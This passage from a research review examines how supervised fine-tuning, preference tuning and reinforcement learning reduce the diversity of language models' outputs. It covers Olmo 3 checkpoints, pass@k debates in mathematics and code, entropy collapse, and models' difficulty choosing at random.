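Where RLVR increased diversity, counting only correct answers leaves most of the small gain. On IFEval, RLVR raised Think's distance by 0.031 over all answers and by 0.028 over correct ones, so the extra variety there wasn't just extra mistakes. Stories have no correct answer, so this check doesn't work for them.

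Karouzos and colleagues then tested whether variety helps with majority voting, which samples 16 answers and keeps the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% and added 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero models. It added 0.4 points for Think, which started at 93% and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both got about 49% on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero trained on mathematics and 7 points for Think with its reasoning suppressed.

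These gains are weak evidence that a model knows several valid methods, because the vote counts only final answers. Two models can both be right 56% of the time and benefit differently from voting. One might have a 56% chance on every question, with its errors scattered over many wrong numbers, so its most common answer is nearly always right. Another might always be right on 56% of the questions and make the same mistake every time on the rest, so voting adds nothing. The base model is closer to the first case. Its answers vary, but a vote over 16 of them still scored lower than a single attempt by Think. On the TruthfulQA question set, where the most common answer is often a popular misconception, voting made every model in the study less accurate.

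### Suppressing the reasoning

The chain of thought itself might make the final answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues put an empty reasoning block at the start of Think's reply, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage.

Their figures support that for 12 of the 15 tasks, over which the finished Think model's average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The exception is summarisation:

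| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning brought diversity almost back to the base model's level but made the summaries much worse. The judge had preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time, and this fell to 12.5%. The extra diversity may largely come from the different ways the summaries went wrong, but the study has no quality-filtered figures for summaries that could settle this.

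Some of the other 12 tasks also changed in ways that their average doesn't show. Without reasoning, stories became slightly more varied (from 0.199 to 0.245), and HumanEval programs became less varied (from 0.117 to 0.060). The story result is in the same direction as Parikh's finding that most models give less conventional one-word answers with thinking off.

With an empty reasoning block, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on geometry. Reasoning therefore made the answers more accurate, but it generally didn't make them more or less varied. Think was trained to always reason first, so an empty reasoning block is unfamiliar input, and a model trained to answer both with and without reasoning might respond differently.

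### Is SFT itself to blame, or the examples?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data determines the stage at which a model loses diversity. The Think model was trained on data from only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity in SFT. The Instruct model was trained on data from more sources. It lost less diversity in SFT, then lost more in DPO.

The comparison in the table is less direct than it appears, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62 points, not from the base model. Instruct's −38 therefore combines a loss of 62 with a gain of 24. That gain came from a second round of supervised fine-tuning and is by far the largest recovery in the study, about six times what RLVR returned to Think.

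On algebra, the second round of SFT raised the distance from 0.054 to 0.132, close to the base model's 0.146. Most of that gain remained when only correct answers were counted, with the distance rising from 0.051 to 0.110. On stories the distance rose only from 0.240 to 0.276, compared with 0.540 for the base model, and on requests from real users it fell. Quality sometimes fell too. The judge's preference for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries over the references dropped from 97% to 20%. DPO then removed most of the diversity that the second round had restored. Still, the second round shows that further training can partly reverse the loss from SFT, and DeepSeek's R1 also had a second round of SFT.

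The two lines differ in the number of teachers, the presence of reasoning in the examples, the starting checkpoint and the DPO pairs. No run changes just one of these, and all the runs belong to one family of models at one size. The design can show at most that data composition "co-varies" with the loss, as the study says in places, but the abstract says that data composition determines the collapse.

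The design also can't separate the effect of SFT from the effect of the models that supplied its examples. DeepSeek-R1 had already been through SFT, RLVR and preference tuning, and a model that learns from its answers will copy any lack of diversity in them. Some of the loss in the SFT column could therefore come from another company's earlier reinforcement learning.

The advice to drop the KL penalty is also unproven. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a penalty can partly restore the diversity lost during DPO. But Instruct's RLVR stage also had no penalty, and its diversity fell. The study includes no run with a penalty for comparison.

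### Other pipelines

Parikh's one-word census includes a stage-by-stage test that does not depend on embeddings. Parikh ran the checkpoints of three open pipelines locally and had each checkpoint answer the 96 prompts 20 times. Two of the pipelines are from the Olmo family, and the third, Tülu 3, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Parikh reports the entropy $H$ of each checkpoint's answers in bits, and the table shows it as an effective number of answers per category, $2^H$.

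| Pipeline | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

SFT loses the most diversity in all three models, and reinforcement learning restores almost none of it. Tülu's small rise, from 7.4 to 8.0, is the only sign of recovery. The base models' figures may be too low, because 20 samples can give at most 20 distinct answers, or too high, because a base model also completes "Name a tree" with things that aren't trees.

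The answers also moved towards those of other models. The 32B OLMo base model gave the panel's most common answer 23% of the time, and the SFT checkpoint 54%. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the share was 57%.

### Do base models already converge?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the cause lies earlier, in pretraining, where models learn to favour certain answers. In their view, SFT only reveals and strengthens that tendency.

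They first sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 Infinity-Chat queries from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, after every post-training stage. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same query was already above 0.7 for most queries, and DPO and RLVR raised it slightly. The queries with the most uniform answers after SFT were also nearly the same ones after RLVR, with rank correlations between stages of 0.87 to 0.99. The comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT added. A similarity of 0.7 also doesn't prove that answers say the same thing, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about that much between answers with different ideas.

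Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five test topics or used the images the researchers expected. One image still predominated in the model's answers on four of the five topics. The researchers then added one more metaphor per topic. When this metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. Far-fetched food images had no effect. After training on a metaphor that began "Time is a sandwich", for example, the model still most often compared time to a river.

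From this they conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That overstates their result, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times. Five copies are about half a percent of that small training set. If two teachers wrote every example and both tended to use the same metaphor for time, it would appear in a much larger share of the relevant examples.

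Parikh found an answer that SFT may have introduced. When asked 199 times to pick a word, the 32B OLMo base model never produced "serendipity". After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. DPO reduced it to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but a made-up random-word tool in the tool-use examples returns it more often than any other word. SFT may still have amplified a faint preference, because a base model that gave the word a probability of one in a thousand would usually not produce it in 199 tries.

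Fortier and colleagues also tested base models directly. When Llama's base model completed "Here is a metaphor about time", the images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of the answers were a river. With the same opening, OLMo's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen's did so in 76%. Answers varied more on other topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image made up between 16% and 31% of answers.

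A base model's variety can be understood as a mixture. Let $w$ stand for the kind of text that the model is continuing, such as a poem, a forum post or an assistant's reply. Then

$$P_{\text{base}}(a \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,P(a \mid w, x)$$

Suppose that 2% of the continuations are in the style of an assistant, and that 87% of those use a river, compared with 10% of the rest. (Only the 87% is a real figure.) About 12% of all continuations then use a river. If SFT makes every reply an assistant's reply, that share rises to 87%, even though the rate within each kind of text hasn't changed. On this account, the base model is both varied and convergent, and SFT loses variety by fixing $w$.

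Parikh's check of the models' probabilities partly supports this. Among about six common answers per category, the base models already gave the panel's favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the 32B OLMo, SFT left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of the answers' combined probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

None of this proves that the preference comes from human text. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may prompt the model to imitate chat assistants' replies in its training data. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen, which converged with less prompting than the others. They did not examine any model's pretraining data.

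### Why studies blame different stages

The older view was that preference tuning causes the loss of diversity. According to the Olmo study, Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced diversity both within and across prompts. The Olmo study also cites other studies that attribute narrower stories to DPO and narrower mathematical reasoning to SFT.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the measurement starts. In Olmo's Instruct line, diversity falls to 62% of the base model's level after SFT and to 39% after DPO, so SFT causes the larger loss. Someone who started measuring at the SFT checkpoint would miss that loss and call preference tuning the main cause.

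The measured loss also depends on the task. DPO cut Instruct's diversity by 53 points on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but by only 9 on stories and 2 on real users' requests. Fortier and colleagues used real users' requests, which helps explain why DPO changed so little in their results.

Other disagreements come partly from what the researchers compared. Parikh's surprisal score measures distance from other models' answers. According to Parikh, a study by Liu (not the one that introduced EAD) measured how alike a single model's own answers are, and attributed the narrowing to preference tuning. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the entropy of each checkpoint's own answers also fell most in SFT. Parikh also describes a study of random generation by Samanta and colleagues, which found that SFT settles a model on a distribution already present in the base model and that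 preference tuning then narrows it further. That pattern fits the Instruct line well.

In the early dispute over OpenAI's models, Janus compared text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from a later base model, code-davinci-002. Some of the differences that people credited to fine-tuning may therefore have been differences between the two base models, which is a more basic problem than the limits of next-token entropy.

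A controlled experiment suggests that the method matters less than what the training rewards. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a disagreement over values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on another. With each method, the favoured side came to dominate the models' default answers, including on topics absent from training, so any of the three can narrow a model's answers when training favours one side. The experiment measured which side an answer takes, not how varied its text is, so it can't rank the stages by how much diversity they remove.

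The models also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. When Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned them only on recognising the two sides, the models regained much of the lost ability, but their default answers stayed mostly as one-sided as before.

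## Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions in mathematics and code?

In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning usually makes a model's first attempt more likely to be correct and its further attempts more alike. Given enough attempts, the original model can therefore solve more problems than the trained one. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model has lost an ability or is only less likely to try other approaches. Most of the debate is about pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

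### How training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k

To estimate pass@k for one problem, a tester draws $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The standard unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^5$ instead gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

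Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems. In an invented example, a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% and the second on 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the seventh attempt. By then the trained model has almost certainly solved the first problem, and further attempts help it very little with the second.

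### Base models overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RL-Zero versions released by other groups. For code and questions about images, the starting models had already gone through some post-training. Each model made up to 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

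The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but the models they started from solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

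Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. These runs are more informative because they follow one model through its training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Stopping training after the first 150 steps would have kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and avoided most of the loss in pass@256.

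The paper's claim that base models *consistently* win at large $k$ is too strong for its data. Yue and colleagues tried five other training algorithms, and with one of them, Reinforce++, the trained model was still ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. The leads were about half a point each, so they could be chance, and the base model might overtake with more attempts. But "tens or hundreds" of attempts is not a reliable rule for when the base model overtakes.

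### Lucky guesses and longer training

One reply is that base models win by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLVR stayed well ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts.

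Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that correct answers might be guesses, and they read some of the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These are small samples from a smaller model, so they don't rule out that guessing matters elsewhere. But the opposing evidence relies on a language model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, and that judge may have passed the trained model's tidier writing more readily. Guessing also can't explain the results in code, because a program very rarely passes every test by chance.

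Another reply is that the training was too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a claim, based on a method called ProRL, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.

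For *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for roughly 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems from five areas, including logic puzzles and science. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains show that long training can keep improving a model, but pass@1 can rise without the model solving any problems it couldn't solve before.

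The disagreement is partly about how many attempts should count. If a base model got each step of a 30-step task right 60% of the time, it would complete the whole task about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raised the success rate on each step to 98%, the model would complete the task 55% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but nobody would have seen it finish the task. For long tasks like this one, making existing steps more reliable is the same as making a new problem solvable.

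### Lost diversity without lost ability

A lower pass@k doesn't show that a model has become worse at anything. In the two-problem example, suppose the first problem can be solved only with algebra and the second only with geometry.

| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries algebra | 90% | 99.8% |
| Succeeds with algebra on the first problem | 33% | 90% |
| Tries geometry | 10% | 0.2% |
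| Succeeds with geometry on the second problem | 20% | 50% |

The success rates in the example come from multiplying how often the model tries a method by how often that method works. The trained model is better at both methods, but it hardly ever tries geometry, so it solves the second problem on only 0.1% of attempts. If a user told it to use geometry, it would succeed half the time. Giving trained models such hints would help show whether they have lost the ability to use a method or just try it less often.

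Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model still trailed, so they concluded that lower entropy explains only part of the gap. However, the test can't rule out a loss of diversity, because two models can have the same total entropy but spread it over different choices. On one benchmark, they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. If the choice between algebra and geometry depended on a single token, that change would raise the probability of geometry from 0.2% to only about 1.6%, still far below the base model's 10%. The rest of the added randomness would go into wording and arithmetic.

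Pass@k can also rise while diversity falls, because a model that has learned better methods can solve more problems even if its answers vary less. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and it beat the base model at every number of attempts. The same kind of training, supervised fine-tuning on a reasoning model's output, removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's final answers.

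### The loss begins in supervised fine-tuning

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) saw pass@k fall before any reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. When they sampled 100 solutions per problem from Gemma, later checkpoints produced fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning from these checkpoints raised pass@1 further, but pass@k at larger $k$ did not recover and sometimes fell again. Members of the same group also reported this in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*.

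For a single problem with success rate $p$, independent attempts give a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$, which depends only on $p$. Diversity matters because it affects how success is spread across problems. Dang and colleagues show that for $k$ of 2 or more

$$E[\text{pass@}k]\le 1-\left[(1-\bar p)^2+\text{Var}(p)\right]^{k/2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate and $\text{Var}(p)$ is its variance across problems. If a model has a 50% chance on every problem, the variance is 0 and pass@2 is 75%. If it is always right on half of the problems and always wrong on the rest, the variance is 0.25 and pass@k stays at 50% for every $k$. During fine-tuning, Gemma moved towards the second case, with success rates close to either 0 or 1.

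The model could still produce many correct answers that ordinary sampling missed. On GSM8K, ordinary sampling found a correct answer within four attempts on 67% of problems at best. Taking the model's four most probable *different* answers would have raised this to 83%, because ordinary sampling used some of its attempts on repeated answers.

Dang and colleagues recovered most of the lost pass@k by averaging two checkpoints, one from early in the fine-tuning and one from late:

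$$w=\tfrac12 w_{\text{early}}+\tfrac12 w_{\text{late}}$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the temperature also made the answers more varied but made the average attempt worse. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than training from either checkpoint.

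The effect was weaker in a larger test. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, pass@k on the AIME never fell, though its growth slowed, and averaging checkpoints still helped. They averaged the checkpoints before reinforcement learning began, so their result shows how to start that stage with more variety, but not whether averaging could restore variety lost during it.

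### How chance removes a solution, and what replay preserves

During reinforcement learning, a model can lose a correct method by chance. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a model with two groups of correct responses, each starting with about 48% of the probability and earning the same reward. The groups would stay equally likely with infinitely many samples per step, but with 8, 16 or 32 samples, one group gained a lead by chance and training widened it.

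In 92% of a further 900 runs, some of which started with unequal groups, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that a batch would contain fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups became common again in the next 200 steps. Sampling luck would also explain why some runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on the number that the model had favoured less at the start.

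Li and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by replaying old solutions. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 problems and stored up to three correct and dissimilar ones per problem. During training, the program compares each stored solution's probability with what it was at the start. If $b$ is the average drop in log-probability per token, the weight on replaying that solution is

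$$g=\max(1-e^{-b},\,0)$$

A solution gets a weight of 0 if it has not become less likely, and 0.5 if its tokens have become half as likely on average. Within a solution, the replay concentrates on the tokens whose probability has dropped most.

The main measure was equation diversity, the number of different equations in a model's solutions to a problem divided by the total number of equations. The table shows the results on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with eight solutions per problem.

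| | Before RLVR | After GRPO | After GRPO with replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation diversity | 0.589 | 0.412 | 0.499 |
| Equation diversity, correct solutions only | 0.566 | 0.392 | 0.471 |
| Embedding distance | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| pass@1 | 72.6% | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| pass@8 | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% |

Ordinary GRPO reduced equation diversity by 30%, and replay prevented about half of that loss. Across six mathematics benchmarks, replay prevented about two fifths of the loss.

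This experiment bears closely on whether reasoning training restores diversity, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. RLVR reduced its variety further. Replay could at best preserve the tuned model's solutions, since the stored examples came from that model and not from the original base model.

The benefits for accuracy are less certain. Average pass@1 was 41.2% with replay, compared with 37.9% for GRPO alone, but about half of that gain came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where it amounts to four more correct answers. GRPO alone barely changed average pass@8, from 59.9% before training to 60.2% after, even though every measure of diversity fell.

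Equation diversity is also a crude measure. Renaming a variable creates a "different" equation, and longer solutions have more chances to repeat one.

Rewarding distinct strategies is another way to keep a model using several methods. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a strategy number in each prompt and rewarded solutions that depended on it, much as *Forty Shades of Blue* did with numbered roles. On GSM8K, pass@k rose by about 3% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B without a loss in pass@1, but pass@k fell for a small model that had been fine-tuned on R1's output.

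### Entropy collapse

Developers of reasoning models also worry about diversity because a model trained with GRPO can learn only from samples that earn different rewards. In entropy collapse, the entropy of the model's output falls sharply early in reinforcement learning, and its samples become too similar for it to learn much from them.

NVIDIA found that sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse. *Scaling Up RL* combines several other measures. One is "clip-higher", from a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Within one update, GRPO typically stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its starting value. That limit is 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, while a token at 90% can't rise far enough to reach its limit. Raising the factor to 1.4, as NVIDIA did, therefore mainly helps rare tokens. The company also used a small KL penalty for drifting from a reference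 model, which it periodically replaced with a recent copy of the model in training. Replacing the reference lets training continue, but each new one has whatever narrowness the model has acquired by then.

Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. NVIDIA found that it kept entropy up, but Yue and colleagues found that adding one barely changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower. The results may differ because NVIDIA started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning, while Yue and colleagues started from a base model.

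Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* that clip-higher did not prevent narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, which uses clip-higher, and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. Diversity of wording, logic and meaning fell steadily under both algorithms. The solutions to most problems ended up in two to four groups with similar structures, so the model had settled on a few methods for each.

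Rewarding entropy directly can improve accuracy. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, added an entropy bonus to correct answers only, because a bonus on all answers also made the mistakes more varied. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way had an average pass@1 of 64.4%, compared with 62.2% with ordinary training.

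Li and colleagues also ran the same method on smaller models, and the results varied. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate than with GRPO, and its equation diversity stayed at about its starting level. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, entropy grew sharply and equation diversity reached 0.99, meaning nearly every equation was different, but average pass@1 was 5.3%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. High entropy preserves a range of outputs for training to explore, but it doesn't ensure that those outputs are valid alternative methods.

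### From solutions to stories

The narrowing extends beyond the training problems but is weaker there. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 45% of training problems ended up with at most two groups of solutions, compared with 22% of mathematics problems the model had not seen in training. Story requests differ from the training data much more than new mathematics problems do, so the effect on stories could be weaker still, or absent. RLVR barely changed the variety of stories written by Olmo 3's reasoning model.

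Variety also means something different in mathematics, where correct solutions to a problem share the same answer and can differ only in method. With a story or an opinion, readers want the content itself to vary. A model could therefore use many methods in mathematics and still write similar stories, or the reverse.

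## Can reasoning models choose at random?

Reasoning models still choose badly when a user just asks for a random number, but many can randomise well if the prompt gives them a procedure. Random choice is a cleaner test of output diversity than mathematics or stories because it is clear what should vary and by how much. A fair coin should come up heads half the time, and neither side is a better answer, so a tester needs no embeddings, reward model or quality filter.

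When a model makes each choice in a separate call, it has no access to its earlier answers, so the results come out even only if each call is random. When it writes a whole list in one call, it can use its earlier answers to balance the later ones, so the list can be even without being random. For example, a list of the numbers 1 to 10 in order is perfectly even because it contains each number exactly once.

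### Base models against their tuned versions

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four models tuned from it, each in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Three of the tuned models came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

In the simplest task, each model generated 1,500 random integers between 0 and 10, in separate calls. All the tuned models favoured 7, which Llama-Instruct gave most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, but by a much smaller margin. In every case, the larger models spread their answers less evenly than the smaller ones.

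The tuned models did better when they wrote ten numbers in one reply. Three of the four 70-billion-parameter versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than their base model did, but mostly by avoiding repeats. A random list of ten numbers typically has three repeats, and only about one list in 650 has none. Every tuned model's lists most often had no repeats, while the base models' lists most often had three, as random lists do.

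West and Potts then had the models play two games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the most likely of seven hiding places. The game scores in the table are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and perfectly random play would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second. The chi-square figures measure how unevenly the numbers appeared in the lists, so lower is better.

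| Task | Size | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists of ten (chi-square) | 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| | 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 |
| | 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 |
| Hide-and-seek | 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 |
| | 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 |

The last two columns directly compare each model before and after RLVR, which is rare. The smaller model got worse at all three tasks. The larger one hardly changed in the games. Its lists became slightly more even, but this is weak evidence of randomness because the tuned models avoid repeats. In the games, neither model recovered a meaningful part of what it had lost. But Tülu 3 is an ordinary assistant whose training ends with a short stage of RLVR, so the comparison can't establish what a reasoning model's much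 longer training would do.

The last task was poetry, which tests creativity rather than randomness. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tülu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and crowdworkers compared them. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, the overall favourite on one, and the most pleasant on none. Raters' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that preference tuning rewards agreeable writing. However, the comparison covered only four topics, and it ranked the best poems instead of measuring how much the poems differed.

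### Computing the probabilities exactly

Counting sampled answers leaves some error in any estimate of the distribution. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided it by reading the probabilities off the model. For each integer $n$ in the range, the program computes

$$P(n)=W_1E_1+W_2E_2$$

The two terms cover the number written without and with a leading space, because a tokeniser usually treats these as different tokens. $W$ is the probability that the model writes the number in that form, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. $E$ is the probability that the model then stops. Without $E$, the probability of "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "17". The program then divides each $P(n)$ by their total, so the results cover only valid answers.

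Ansari had usable tuned counterparts for 15 base models, and tuning made the distribution less even in every pair. For five of these pairs, the table gives the total variation distance between an even spread and the models' answers when asked for a number from 1 to 30. The largest possible distance is 0.967.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned model's favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 17 |
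| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. Its base model had given 17 slightly less than an even share, so tuning didn't simply strengthen an existing favourite. Qwen3-1.7B's base model preferred 17, with a probability of 17.8%, but its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%. These results fit poorly with Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning amplifies preferences already in the base model, at least for numbers. The tuned models were alike in almost never choosing a multiple of 10 between 1 and 100, whereas the base models chose those numbers about as often as chance would predict.

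Ansari's prompts for the base models included two worked examples, with 4 and 9 as the answers, while the prompts for the tuned models included none. The examples may have led the base models to vary their answers. This difference in prompts is unlikely to explain a change as large as Gemma's, but it could account for some of the smaller ones.

Ansari ran every Qwen3 model with thinking off, so the results don't cover reasoning. This was necessary because Qwen3 models normally think before they answer. With the default prompt, the smallest model had a 99.97% probability of opening with a reasoning block, which left almost no chance that it would open with a number. An exact calculation with thinking on would have to add up the probability of each number over every possible chain of thought. There are far too many chains to do that, so testers have to use sampling for reasoning models in normal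 use.

### Describing a distribution without being able to draw from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that models fail to choose at random even when they understand the request. They asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it chose 42 in 78% of them. When they forbade 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. People also have favourites, but weaker ones. Ansari cites pooled studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people named 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9.

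GPT-4o also failed when the prompt spelled out the probabilities. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, it switched to B. It had evidently used the instruction to pick the most likely answer. But when asked to *describe* the distribution in a single call, it was off by an average of only 0.03 in total variation distance, compared with 0.52 for answers drawn one at a time.

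Prompting GPT-4o to reason hardly helped. Telling it to think step by step reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.43, and walking it through a sampling algorithm reduced it to 0.48. Such an algorithm might pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if the number is 70 or less, which works only if the number is random. A model that picks 42 most of the time will answer A most of the time, and its second most common pick, 37, also leads to A.

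In a simulated survey, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of a person and an opinion question, and repeated each combination 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. When asked once for the whole population's answers, the model came closer to real survey results, with a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46 for simulated individuals.

They also followed OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, through its training. Its average distance from five target distributions rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. As in the smaller Tülu model, RLVR came last and made the results slightly worse. These are the only two comparisons here that isolate the RLVR stage, and both involve assistants that answer directly.

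### Thinking before choosing

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) studied mostly reasoning models, with thinking on. The researchers asked for a single value per call and repeated the call 1,024 times. None of the models tested statistically, from Qwen3-8B to Gemini 3.0 Pro, produced an acceptable sample of digits from 0 to 9. For Qwen3-32B, the probability of getting results so uneven by chance was about $10^{-235}$. This probability depends on the sample size as well as the bias, but working backwards from it gives a bias equivalent to using only about five of the ten digits.

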